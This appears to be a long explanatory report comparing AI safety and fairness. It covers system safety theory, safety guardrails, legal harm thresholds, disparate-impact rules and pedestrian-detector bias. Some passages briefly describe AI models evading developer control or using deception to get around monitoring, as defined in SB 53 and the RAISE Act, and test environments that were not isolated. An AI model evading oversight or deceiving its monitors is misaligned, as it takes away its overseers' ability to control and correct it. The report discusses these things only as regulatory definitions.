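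Nancy Leveson's theory of system safety addresses accidents like this. Dobbe (2022) explains in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* Leveson's view that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A car whose camera often fails can be safe if it pulls over whenever this happens. A car can also be dangerous when all its parts work, if they work badly together.

In later work, Leveson defines a hazard relative to a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. A gap of 40 metres on the wet road is a hazard because the rear car will crash if the driver in front brakes as hard as possible. RSS's "dangerous situation" is much the same idea. Designers can't control the driver in front, so they have to keep the car out of the hazardous state.

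The theory replaces chains of events with constraints and the people or machines that enforce them, called controllers. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and a model of the process it controls. Accidents often occur when that model doesn't match reality. Uber's software could detect Herzberg and could brake, but its model didn't include people crossing there. The operator knew that people cross roads and could also brake, but wasn't watching. The managers could have watched the operator and put a second operator back in the car, but they seldom looked at the recordings.

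*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) compares two methods of looking for such problems before an accident happens. In one, failure mode and effects analysis, analysts break a system into its functions and consider how each could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. (The paper says the third scale runs from least to most likely to be detected, presumably by mistake, since that would give easily detected failures a higher priority.) A failure scored 10, 2 and 3 gets the same product, 60, as one scored 3, 4 and 5, although the first might kill someone and the second might only be a nuisance.

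System-theoretic process analysis, which is based on Leveson's work, doesn't score likelihood. It has four steps:

1. Identify the people affected, what they value and which losses would matter to them.
2. Draw the control structure, including who or what gives commands and receives feedback.
3. For each command, ask what would happen if it were wrong, missing or badly timed.
4. Work out how each of these unsafe commands could come about.

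For Uber, the third step would include "the system doesn't brake when someone is in the car's path". The fourth would lead analysts to the one-second delay, which an analysis of failures could overlook because the delay was a deliberate feature, not a failure.

The first step also allows for harms other than crashes. Dobbe applies the theory to a scandal in the Netherlands, where officials using a system that classified people by risk wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the system's designers should have modelled what a false accusation does to a family, which would have given them a reason to require safeguards such as a proper way to appeal. In the benefits office from the first section, the false positive rate measures wrongful suspensions, but a process model would also cover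 what happens to the claimants afterwards.

Selbst and colleagues left open how far an analysis should extend beyond the software. Dobbe's partial answer is that it should include the conditions related to accidents over which designers have some control. This would include Uber's staffing but not Herzberg's drug use. Because the analysis is so broad, the method produces a list of constraints rather than a proof or a probability, and the list depends on what the analysts can imagine. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assess the ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They concluded that both methods could give this work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

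### General AI systems

Some researchers want to extend safety proofs from vehicles to AI systems in general, an approach known as *guaranteed safe AI*. It uses a world model to describe how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification to state which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to check that the system meets the specification in every case the world model allows. In the following-distance rule, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits a, b and B. The specification is that the rear car never hits the front one, and the verifier is the theorem prover.

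Both the world model and the specification are much harder to write for a general assistant. The model would have to describe the people and software the assistant deals with, and no simple equation expresses "nobody comes to harm". The verifier can't make up for a poor world model, because it checks the system only against that model. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that test environments they had assumed to be isolated were not.

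Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to learn the world model from data. Their Predictor would estimate the probability that a statement is true, and its training would never reward it for what its answers bring about. A guardrail then uses the Predictor's own estimates to decide whether to release an answer. If H is a harmful event, the guardrail withholds the answer when

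log-odds of H if the system answers − log-odds of H if it abstains > α

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and α is a threshold that people set. The baseline is abstaining, much as side-effect penalties compare an action with doing nothing. The table applies the rule to three invented cases with α = 0.5.

| Probability of H if the system abstains | Probability of H if it answers | Difference in log-odds | Result |
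|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Withhold |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Release |

For small probabilities, the rule depends on how many times larger the risk becomes rather than how much is added. It blocks an answer that adds one chance in a million and allows one that adds ten percentage points. A lower α would block the third answer too, but also many that add almost nothing to a tiny risk. Blocking such answers matters most when abstaining is itself dangerous, for instance when a doctor is waiting for advice about a patient who may die without it.

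Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. They argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training does not push it to do so. For example, if H required 20 independent errors in the same direction, each with a probability of one half, the chance of all 20 would be about one in a million, compared with one half if H required only one error.

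The argument therefore suits catastrophes that would take many coordinated errors, but it offers little protection against a wrongly refused benefit, which takes only one error. The proof also leaves people to specify H, which includes deciding whose losses count and how serious they have to be.

Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power from their safety guarantee. They measure safety against the best prediction the available data support, which may be wrong. The guarantee would still hold if a Predictor trained on too few examples of people crossing away from crosswalks underestimated the danger to someone like Herzberg.

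## Legal and company thresholds for serious harm

Bengio and colleagues leave people to specify which events count as harmful and how serious they must be. Lawmakers and AI companies have had to make these decisions, because nobody can obey a duty to prevent or report serious harm without knowing what it includes. Safety rules often set a minimum amount of harm, such as a number of deaths. Anti-discrimination rules mostly compare groups, so a system can violate them even if the harm it causes is far below a safety rule's minimum.

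### Safety thresholds

California's SB 53 was the first American state law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

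The statute, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

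- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these as alternatives to the casualty figure, but the statute requires both. The statute covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

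An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people instead of 50, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. That draft also counted damage to "rights in money or property", which would cover a wrongly refused payment more easily than the final wording does.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul thought the original too broad and not specific enough, and the amendment aligns the act with California's SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

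Some duties in the amended act apply even without a catastrophe. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what counts as a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts if it injures even one person. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

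The EU's AI Act defines risk as safety engineers do, by combining the probability of harm with its severity, and sets no casualty threshold. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment. A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights also counts, so the definition covers discrimination as well as deaths and blackouts. "Systemic risk", a separate term, applies only to the most capable general-purpose models. It covers large-scale effects on the EU market, including foreseeable damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

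OpenAI sets a much higher bar in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Other AI companies have similar policies. *Whose Safety?* reports that most of them set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. The two exceptions it names are NVIDIA's framework, under which "unlawful discrimination at scale" triggers a review by an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

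### Fairness thresholds

The best-known numerical test for discrimination is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and other employment decisions. It turns the comparison of selection rates into a ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Under the 1978 guidelines, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but an employer can still defend a hiring test as job-related and necessary. The ratio is unreliable when the numbers are small. If an employer hires 6 of 20 applicants from one group and 8 of 20 from another, the ratio is 0.75. One more hire from the first group would raise it to 0.875.

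New York City uses the same ratio in Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Before an employer uses an automated hiring tool, an independent auditor must have checked it for bias within the past year, and the employer must have published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can meet the audit requirement by publishing that figure, though it may still be breaking other discrimination laws.

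The four-fifths rule belongs to the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Federal enforcement has weakened. In April 2025, an executive order directed agencies to give enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its civil rights regulations for organisations that receive its funding.

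Job applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law. People refused by a federally funded benefits programme have less recourse, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under the disparate-impact regulations for such programmes, which leaves enforcement to the government.

### Two cases with opposite results

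Suppose a state agency uses a model to decide who gets a one-off payment of $500. It receives 100,000 applications from each of two groups, and approves 30% of group A's and 42% of group B's. Of the people it refuses, 40,000 are entitled to the payment, so its mistakes cost them $20 million in total.

The impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.42 = 0.71, which fails the four-fifths test, though that rule was written for employment and has no legal force here. The $20 million is 2% of California's $1 billion threshold. The total would exceed that threshold only if the agency refused more than 2 million people who were entitled to the money. Even then, SB 53 wouldn't apply, because an eligibility model that makes ordinary mistakes does none of the three things the law lists.

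Now suppose a frontier model, acting without human oversight, attacks the electricity grid in a region of 3 million people. The power cut kills 300 people and causes $5 billion of damage. Every group has the same death rate, 1 in 10,000.

| Definition | Refused payments | Attack on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Fails (0.71) | Passes (1.0) |
| SB 53's catastrophic harm | Far below | Above |
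| OpenAI's severe harm | Far below | Below |
| EU serious incident | Yes, if it breaches rights under EU law | Yes |

The attack reverses the results of the first two tests. Safety thresholds can also differ widely, since 300 deaths are six times California's figure but well short of OpenAI's "thousands".

Neither the ratio nor the total loss measures the harm to claimants very well. The ratio doesn't depend on whether the refusals were mistakes. If 20,000 of the wrongful refusals fell on each group, correcting them all would raise the approval rates to 50% and 62%, and the ratio to 0.81, which passes. But the agency could also pass by wrongly refusing another 4,500 people in group B, which would raise the ratio to 0.8 and cost claimants a further $2.25 million. A $500 loss adds the same amount to the total whether or not the claimant needs the money for rent.

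The four-fifths rule is also poorly suited to rare disasters. Suppose the attack killed 2 in 10,000 people in one group and 1 in 10,000 in the other. If one compares survival rates, 99.98% and 99.99%, the ratio is almost exactly 1, even though members of the first group were twice as likely to die.

### How likely a harm has to be

The agency can calculate its impact ratio from past decisions. With 200,000 applications, the 95% interval is narrow, from about 0.70 to 0.73. The agency needs a forecast only to claim that next year's ratio will be similar.

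Catastrophe thresholds mostly concern events that haven't happened, and the laws are vague about how probable those events must be. SB 53 gives no number for a "foreseeable and material" risk. The original RAISE bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as a narrower standard. A 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster might well be a foreseeable and material risk, but the disaster would be hard to call probable. The EU's definition of risk includes probability but sets no minimum. Its definition of a serious incident doesn't need one, because the incident has already occurred.

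History offers little help with events that have no precedent. If something hasn't happened in n independent years, the highest annual probability p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Five years without a catastrophe are compatible with an annual probability of catastrophe of up to 45%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the models and their users would have to stay much the same throughout.

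Analysts can instead divide the event into steps and estimate each one. For a biological attack, the calculation might be

P(disaster) = P(someone tries) × P(the model gives enough help) × P(defences fail) × P(more than 50 casualties)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. With estimates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the result is 1 in 1,000. If each of the four should be twice as high, the true figure is 16 in 1,000. Tests of a model can improve the second estimate, but they reveal little about how many people will try or how well the authorities will respond. The calculation also leaves out any route to disaster that the analysts didn't think of.

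Companies partly avoid having to estimate the probability of harm by setting capability thresholds. Under such a threshold, a developer has to add safeguards if it finds that its model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, regardless of how many novices want one. This rule is easier to apply than one based on probability, but it doesn't show how the danger compares with harms that are already happening.

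That comparison can change greatly with the estimated probability of disaster. A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a disaster costing $20 billion has an average cost of $20 million a year, the same as the cost of the benefits agency's mistakes if the agency repeats them every year. At 16 in 1,000, the average cost is $320 million a year.

### What safety research should cover

Researchers disagree about whether the benefits agency's mistakes are a safety problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that they are. They count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI as AI safety, whether those harms are biased decisions or large-scale terrorism. They reject two narrower definitions that they find in the field, one limited to catastrophes caused by future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering.

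One argument is that small and large harms often have the same cause. For example, language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both are in their training data. Most technical safety research also uses existing models, and its methods aren't specific to catastrophes. A definition based on engineering has a different weakness, since it would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent agent would have reason to seek power.

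Harding and Kirk-Giannini's other argument is practical. If funders judged every project by how much harm it would prevent, they would not automatically put present harms last, and researchers who study bias would also have a say in policy. One objection is that catastrophes would then receive less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would keep its priority wherever it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it often wouldn't.

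The practical argument depends on funders being able to tell which projects prevent the most harm. The calculation for a biological attack shows how hard this is. Funders who can't compare the two kinds of work might reasonably reserve some money for each. Doing so is compatible with calling both safety research.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition also leaves out some AI ethics work on power, legitimacy and justice that isn't aimed at reducing harm. For example, a right to an explanation for a refused payment might be valuable even if it prevents no future mistakes.

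Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, want a smaller expansion. System safety engineers have traditionally dealt with physical harm to people, property and the environment. Fearnley and colleagues would add psychological harm, from brief distress to serious mental illness, but not systemic harms such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy. (These "systemic harms" are damage to communities and social structures, whereas the EU's "systemic risk" concerns powerful general-purpose models.)

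They object to including systemic harms for two reasons. First, engineers have no workable way to assess these harms, which develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy. Second, a field responsible for every bad outcome would lose its focus. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

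Psychological harm seems more manageable to Fearnley and colleagues because clinicians already have ways to measure it and lawmakers have accepted it as a safety matter. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological". Fearnley and colleagues show how the bow-tie diagram, an existing engineering method, could include psychological harm. The analyst puts an unwanted event, such as a chatbot producing abusive text, in the middle. Its causes go on the left, with measures to prevent it, such as adversarial testing. Its consequences go on the right, with measures to limit them, such as a cap on chatbot use. Even mild frustration counts as harm, but the system is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable.

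Under this proposal, the distress of the 40,000 wrongly refused claimants would be a safety matter, while the gap between the two groups would belong to ethics. This division would make assessment easier, but it could hide the connection if a single fault in the model caused both. If difficulty of assessment is enough to exclude discrimination, it should also count against including some catastrophes, such as loss of control. Engineers can't readily measure the chance that a future model will escape human control, and that chance also depends on politics and the economy.

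### Whose harms get counted

Legal definitions also affect what companies disclose. In the US, companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission must report "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with company filings from before and after each one. They checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk, not whether it had mentioned the incident.

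In half the cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to social systems, such as disinformation and concentrations of power. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

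Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to cost. A person harmed by a privacy breach can sue, which gives investors a reason to care, but damage to public debate rarely gives any one person grounds to sue. The benefits example fits this explanation. If a supplier with $50 billion in annual revenue built the agency's model, the claimants' $20 million loss would equal 0.04% of that revenue, and the supplier might never have to pay any of it. But Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures, not costs, so they can't rule out that companies failed to report risks that mattered to investors.

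Disclosure has improved for some harms. Companies failed to disclose 85% of representational harms, such as demeaning depictions of a group, before 2024 but only 3% since. For harms to social systems, the undisclosed share has stayed above 95%. These figures probably understate what companies failed to disclose, because a general warning about a type of risk counted as disclosure. They also exclude private companies such as OpenAI. The EU's serious-incident rules don't provide the missing public information, since providers of high-risk systems report to authorities and not to the public.

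*Whose Safety?* examines a similar question about research. Of the 2,182 safety papers it identified at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, 11.3% mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Studies showing that toxic-language filters harm speakers of African American English appeared as ethics papers, even though the filters are safety measures.

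The paper concludes that the distinction between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Its evidence for that motive is weaker than its evidence for the omission. As the paper acknowledges, the classification placed most work on social bias under ethics from the start. An abstract can also leave out people whom the full text discusses. Catastrophes were rare in the safety papers too, only 28 of which (1.3%) were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most safety papers dealt with technical subjects such as interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses and training them to behave as intended.

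### How separate the fields are

Studies of collaboration also find a divide. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations linked authors in the same category. More than 85% of the connections between the fields came from 5% of the papers. Removing the 400 best-connected authors from the network raised the share of collaborations within a category to 90.7%.

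In the same data, 51% of authors with at least two papers used some vocabulary from each field. This suggests that the divide is less complete than it appears from the 83.1% figure, although the classification relied on keywords and so doesn't prove that half of these authors worked on both subjects in depth.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged from the other field and looked more closely at the remaining 163. Of these, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns without much engagement, 59 tried to connect them and 32 attacked the other field's approach. The connecting papers often dealt with human values, such as the question of whose values a safety training method should instil. None dealt with robustness to attacks, which about 20% of the disengaged papers covered.

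These labels are uncertain because the researchers and the language model that classified the papers often disagreed at first about how much a paper engaged with the other field. The pattern is still plausible, since a method for learning human preferences raises the question of whose preferences to learn, while a method for resisting attacks can seem purely technical. But a filter that stops attacks and also blocks harmless messages in one group's dialect would be a problem for both fields.

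### Vagueness that a number can't remove

Closer cooperation wouldn't necessarily produce an agreed threshold. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics alone can't remove the vagueness in the idea of safety. They compare it to the puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes one grain at a time. California's threshold raises a similar question. An incident that kills 51 people is above it and one that kills 50 is below it, but it is hard to believe that one death separates a catastrophe from a lesser disaster.

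Philosophers have explained such vagueness in three ways, and Dobbe and colleagues connect each to a different approach to AI. Some think there is an exact boundary that people haven't discovered. This resembles the hope in AI safety that a system can learn what people really want by observing their choices. Others think no such boundary exists, because values differ too much to be measured on a single scale. Critics of facial recognition who take this view may reject the technology rather than try to lower its error rates. A third group thinks the boundary depends on how a community uses the word. Dobbe and colleagues place much fairness research in this group, which has many definitions of bias for different settings.

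They consider each approach incomplete. Watching people's choices may require intrusive surveillance, and a refusal doesn't specify what to build instead. A fairness measure can leave designers to decide which community's meaning to use. Some decisions are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, where neither option is better but the two aren't equal. Choosing between fewer wrongful refusals and a smaller gap between groups might be a hard choice.

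Dobbe and colleagues conclude that developers should discuss such choices with the people affected, throughout a system's design and use, and give them ways to object. For the benefits agency, this could mean asking claimants which mistakes do the most damage before deciding what the model should minimise. The recommendation is harder to apply to a catastrophe threshold, because almost anyone might be a victim and nobody knows who will be.

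Numerical thresholds are still useful despite this argument, because a developer has to know when to file a report, and without a fixed number each company could choose one that suited it. But better forecasts can't determine whether that number should be 50 or 100.

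## A pedestrian detector measured for fairness and for safety

A pedestrian detector is software that finds people in images from a car's cameras. Fairness researchers have compared how often detectors miss people from different groups. Safety engineers ask how likely a miss is to injure someone, which depends on much more than the detector.

### Miss rates by age, gender, skin tone and light

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested four general object detectors and four specialised pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Annotators labelled people as male or female and as adults or children, and one dataset already had labels for skin tone. A person counts as found if the detector's box roughly matches the labelled one. The miss rate is the share of people a detector fails to find, so comparing it between groups amounts to the equal opportunity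 test from the COMPAS dispute. The table averages the results for the eight detectors.

| | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Men | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Lighter skin | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Darker skin | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The paper gives the difference as 20.14%, but this figure is in percentage points. In relative terms, the detectors missed children 85% more often.

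The detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate by day. At night, every detector missed women more often than men, and the difference was significant for six detectors. Average miss rates were close across skin tones, although three of the four general detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points.

Children may be harder to detect because they take up fewer pixels. Li and colleagues found that undetected people tended to have small bounding boxes, but they didn't compare children with adults of the same size in the image.

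Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, and the published percentages imply that 71 of them appeared at night and about 20 in rain. Three of the specialised detectors had no significant age gap in rain. This probably reflects the small sample, since the average gap was about the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3).

A larger study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), looked at posture instead. It tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were worse at finding people with straight elbows, people with their legs together and people seen from the side. The side view matters most for safety because it usually means someone is crossing the road.

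The miss rate also depends on how confident a detector must be before it reports a person. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised this confidence threshold from 0 to 0.25, the miss rate of one detector, ALFNet, rose from 7% to 34%. With a low threshold, a detector finds more people but raises more false alarms, the problem that led Uber's engineers to delay emergency braking. Neither study could compare false alarms by group, because objects mistaken for people have no age or gender.

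### From a missed detection to an injury

Both studies used single images, but a car's camera takes many images per second. If a detector had an independent 43.89% chance of missing a child in each image, its chance of missing the child in ten images in a row would be about 1 in 3,800. For an adult, with a 23.75% chance per image, it would be about 1 in 1.75 million. The risk would be small for both, but more than 450 times higher for the child.

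But misses aren't independent. A detector that fails to recognise a small or partly hidden child in one image will probably fail in the next one too. If the detector always missed the same people, the chance of going undetected would stay at 44% for a child and 24% for an adult, however many images it processed. The single-image results are therefore compatible with a child being anywhere from about twice to hundreds of times as likely as an adult to go undetected.

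A late detection can also be as bad as none. Suppose a car travels at 30 mph, takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². It needs about 19.5 metres to stop, so if it first detects a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, it stops in time. If it first detects them at 15 metres, it hits them at about 18 mph, and at 10 metres, about 26 mph. Missing someone far away may do no harm if the detector finds them while the car still has room to stop.

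Other sensors may find someone the camera misses, but as the Tempe crash showed, detecting a person doesn't guarantee a good decision.

An estimate of injuries combines these steps with exposure, meaning how often people end up in front of the car:

injuries = encounters × P(the person enters the car's path) × P(the car reacts too late) × P(injury if it does)

In an invented example, a fleet of cars encounters 900,000 adults and 100,000 children in a year. One adult in 1,000 and three children in 1,000 step into a car's path, which makes 900 adults and 300 children. The cars react too late to 2% of these adults and 6% of these children, which is 18 of each. Half of the late reactions cause an injury, so the fleet injures nine adults and nine children. The children's miss rate is three times the adults', but their risk of injury per encounter is nine times as high. Risk in the engineers' sense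 also depends on how serious each injury is.

A car can also detect every pedestrian and still treat them differently, which a test of the detector alone wouldn't reveal. Studies of human drivers have found that Black pedestrians wait about 30% longer to cross than white pedestrians. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) presents a benchmark for similar biases in language models that decide when a car should yield.

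### Three versions of one detector

Suppose the fleet's developer can keep the current detector, version A, or replace it with version B or version C. Adults make up 90% of encounters and children 10%. Here a "miss" means the car reacts too late. The last row uses the same assumptions as the injury estimate above.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' miss rate | 2% | 3% | 1% |
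| Children's miss rate | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Average | 2.4% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Gap | 4 points | 0 | 4 points |
| Ratio | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Worst group | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Injuries per year | 18 | 18 | 12 |

The average and the number of injuries favour version C. The gap, the ratio and the worst group's miss rate favour version B.

Version C is better than version A for both adults and children. Yet the two have the same gap, and a developer who judged them by the ratio would keep version A. Choosing between real detectors by their gap can also mislead. Of the eight that Li and colleagues tested, CSP had the smallest age gap, 12.7 percentage points, while Faster RCNN's was 20.8. But CSP missed 50% of children, nearly twice Faster RCNN's 26%, and 38% of adults, compared with 5% for Faster RCNN.

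Versions B and C are harder to compare. In 1,000 encounters, version B misses 27 adults and 3 children, and version C misses 9 adults and 5 children. B therefore misses two fewer children but 18 more adults. Judged by total harm, B is better only if missing a child is more than nine times as bad as missing an adult. In the injury estimate, where children step into the road more often, B injures three fewer children and nine more adults, so B is better if injuring a child is more than three times as bad as injuring an adult.

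Better data on exposure can therefore change how many adult injuries the developer has to accept to prevent one injury to a child, but it can't determine how many the developer should accept. The baseline also matters, because replacing version A with B would make the roads more dangerous for adults than they are now, while replacing it with C would make them safer for everyone.

*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) proposes measures of fairness based on what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. This approach doesn't settle which version is better either, because someone who wanted the lowest overall chance of being missed would choose version C, while someone who mainly feared ending up in the worse-off group would choose B.

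### Seldonian algorithms

Some methods can handle fairness and safety together. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas, da Silva and colleagues proposed "Seldonian" learning algorithms, which limit the probability of any undesirable behaviour a user can define and measure. A later version appeared in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*.

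The user supplies a function g, which is above zero when a model misbehaves, and a tolerance δ. If a is the algorithm, D is the training data and a(D) is the resulting model, the algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

For the pedestrian detector, a safety limit might be g = children's miss rate − 0.03, and a fairness limit might be g = |children's miss rate − adults' miss rate| − 0.02. A user can impose both limits. Version B meets them, and versions A and C violate both.

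The probability refers to the random choice of training data, not to individual pedestrians. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm has up to a 5% chance of returning a model that violates the limit, and the fleet would then use that model every day.

A simple Seldonian algorithm works like this:

1. Set aside part of the data for a final test.
2. Use the rest to find a model that performs well and seems likely to meet the limits.
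3. Use the test data to calculate an upper confidence bound on g.
4. Return the model if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise, report "No Solution Found".

Suppose the test data contain 1,000 encounters with children and the new model misses 20 of them. The approximate 95% upper bound on the miss rate is

0.02 + 1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1000) ≈ 0.027

This is below the 3% limit, so the model passes. If the model misses 4 of 200 children, the measured rate is the same, but the bound is about 3.6% and the algorithm returns no model. A developer with too little data therefore can't deploy the model, whereas in an ordinary fairness audit too little data often means that the auditor finds no violation.

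The calculation relies on an approximation that works well only with enough data. Hoeffding's inequality, another test that Thomas and colleagues mention, doesn't use this approximation, but it requires about 15,000 encounters with children to confirm that a measured rate of 2% meets the 3% limit.

In one experiment, on fairness, the team used real data from 43,303 students to predict grade point averages over the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exam scores. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the team's own account, gives the difference in average error as about 0.3 points on a 4-point scale. The team required two Seldonian algorithms to keep this difference within 0.05 points with 95% probability. Both did so and always found a solution.

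The team also applied five common fairness criteria, including equal selection rates and equalized odds, to predictions of whether a student's average would exceed 3.0. According to UMass Amherst, every non-Seldonian method in the comparison was very unfair by at least one of the criteria. The same Seldonian algorithm could enforce any of the five because a user can type in a new formula.

The other experiment concerned safety. A simulated person with type 1 diabetes injects insulin before each meal, and the algorithm tries to improve the rule for choosing the dose. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. If r(θ) is the expected amount of hypoglycemia under dosing rule θ, and θ₀ is the current rule, the limit is

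g(θ) = r(θ) − r(θ₀)

The new rule must therefore not increase hypoglycemia. A standard learning algorithm often proposed rules that increased it, even though its objective penalised hypoglycemia. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a rule, and it could improve the dosing with three to six months of data. This result came from a simulator, and Stanford News (2019) reported that the researchers weren't ready to test the algorithm on people.

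The user still has to choose g, δ and the baseline. Under the diabetes limit, a patient who already has frequent hypoglycemia may continue to have it. Thomas and colleagues also say that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

The guarantee no longer holds if future cases differ from the data. A detector that passes its test in a sunny city may miss far more than 3% of children in snow. The guarantee also fails if a developer who gets no solution keeps adjusting the model and testing it on the same data until one version passes by luck.

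*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) addresses changing conditions in group fairness audits. Its method calculates the worst result for any population within a set distance of the data, where distance measures how much the data would have to change to match that population. The auditor chooses the distance, much as engineers choose which disturbances a proof about a driving system covers.

### Fairness risk measures

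*Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) combines the groups' expected losses into a single score that training can minimise, whereas a limit only separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones. The name comes from finance, where a risk measure quantifies how much an investment might lose.

They list seven conditions that a score should meet. One is monotonicity, which means that a model that is at least as good for every group can't get a worse score. The ratio fails this condition because it ranks version A above version C. Another is aversity, which requires the score to be worse than the average whenever groups have different losses. The plain average fails aversity.

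Adding the gap to the average doesn't work either. Version A would score 2.4 + 4 = 6.4. If the developer raised the adults' miss rate from 2% to 6%, the score would improve to 6.0, although the change would help nobody. Monotonicity rules out this kind of levelling down.

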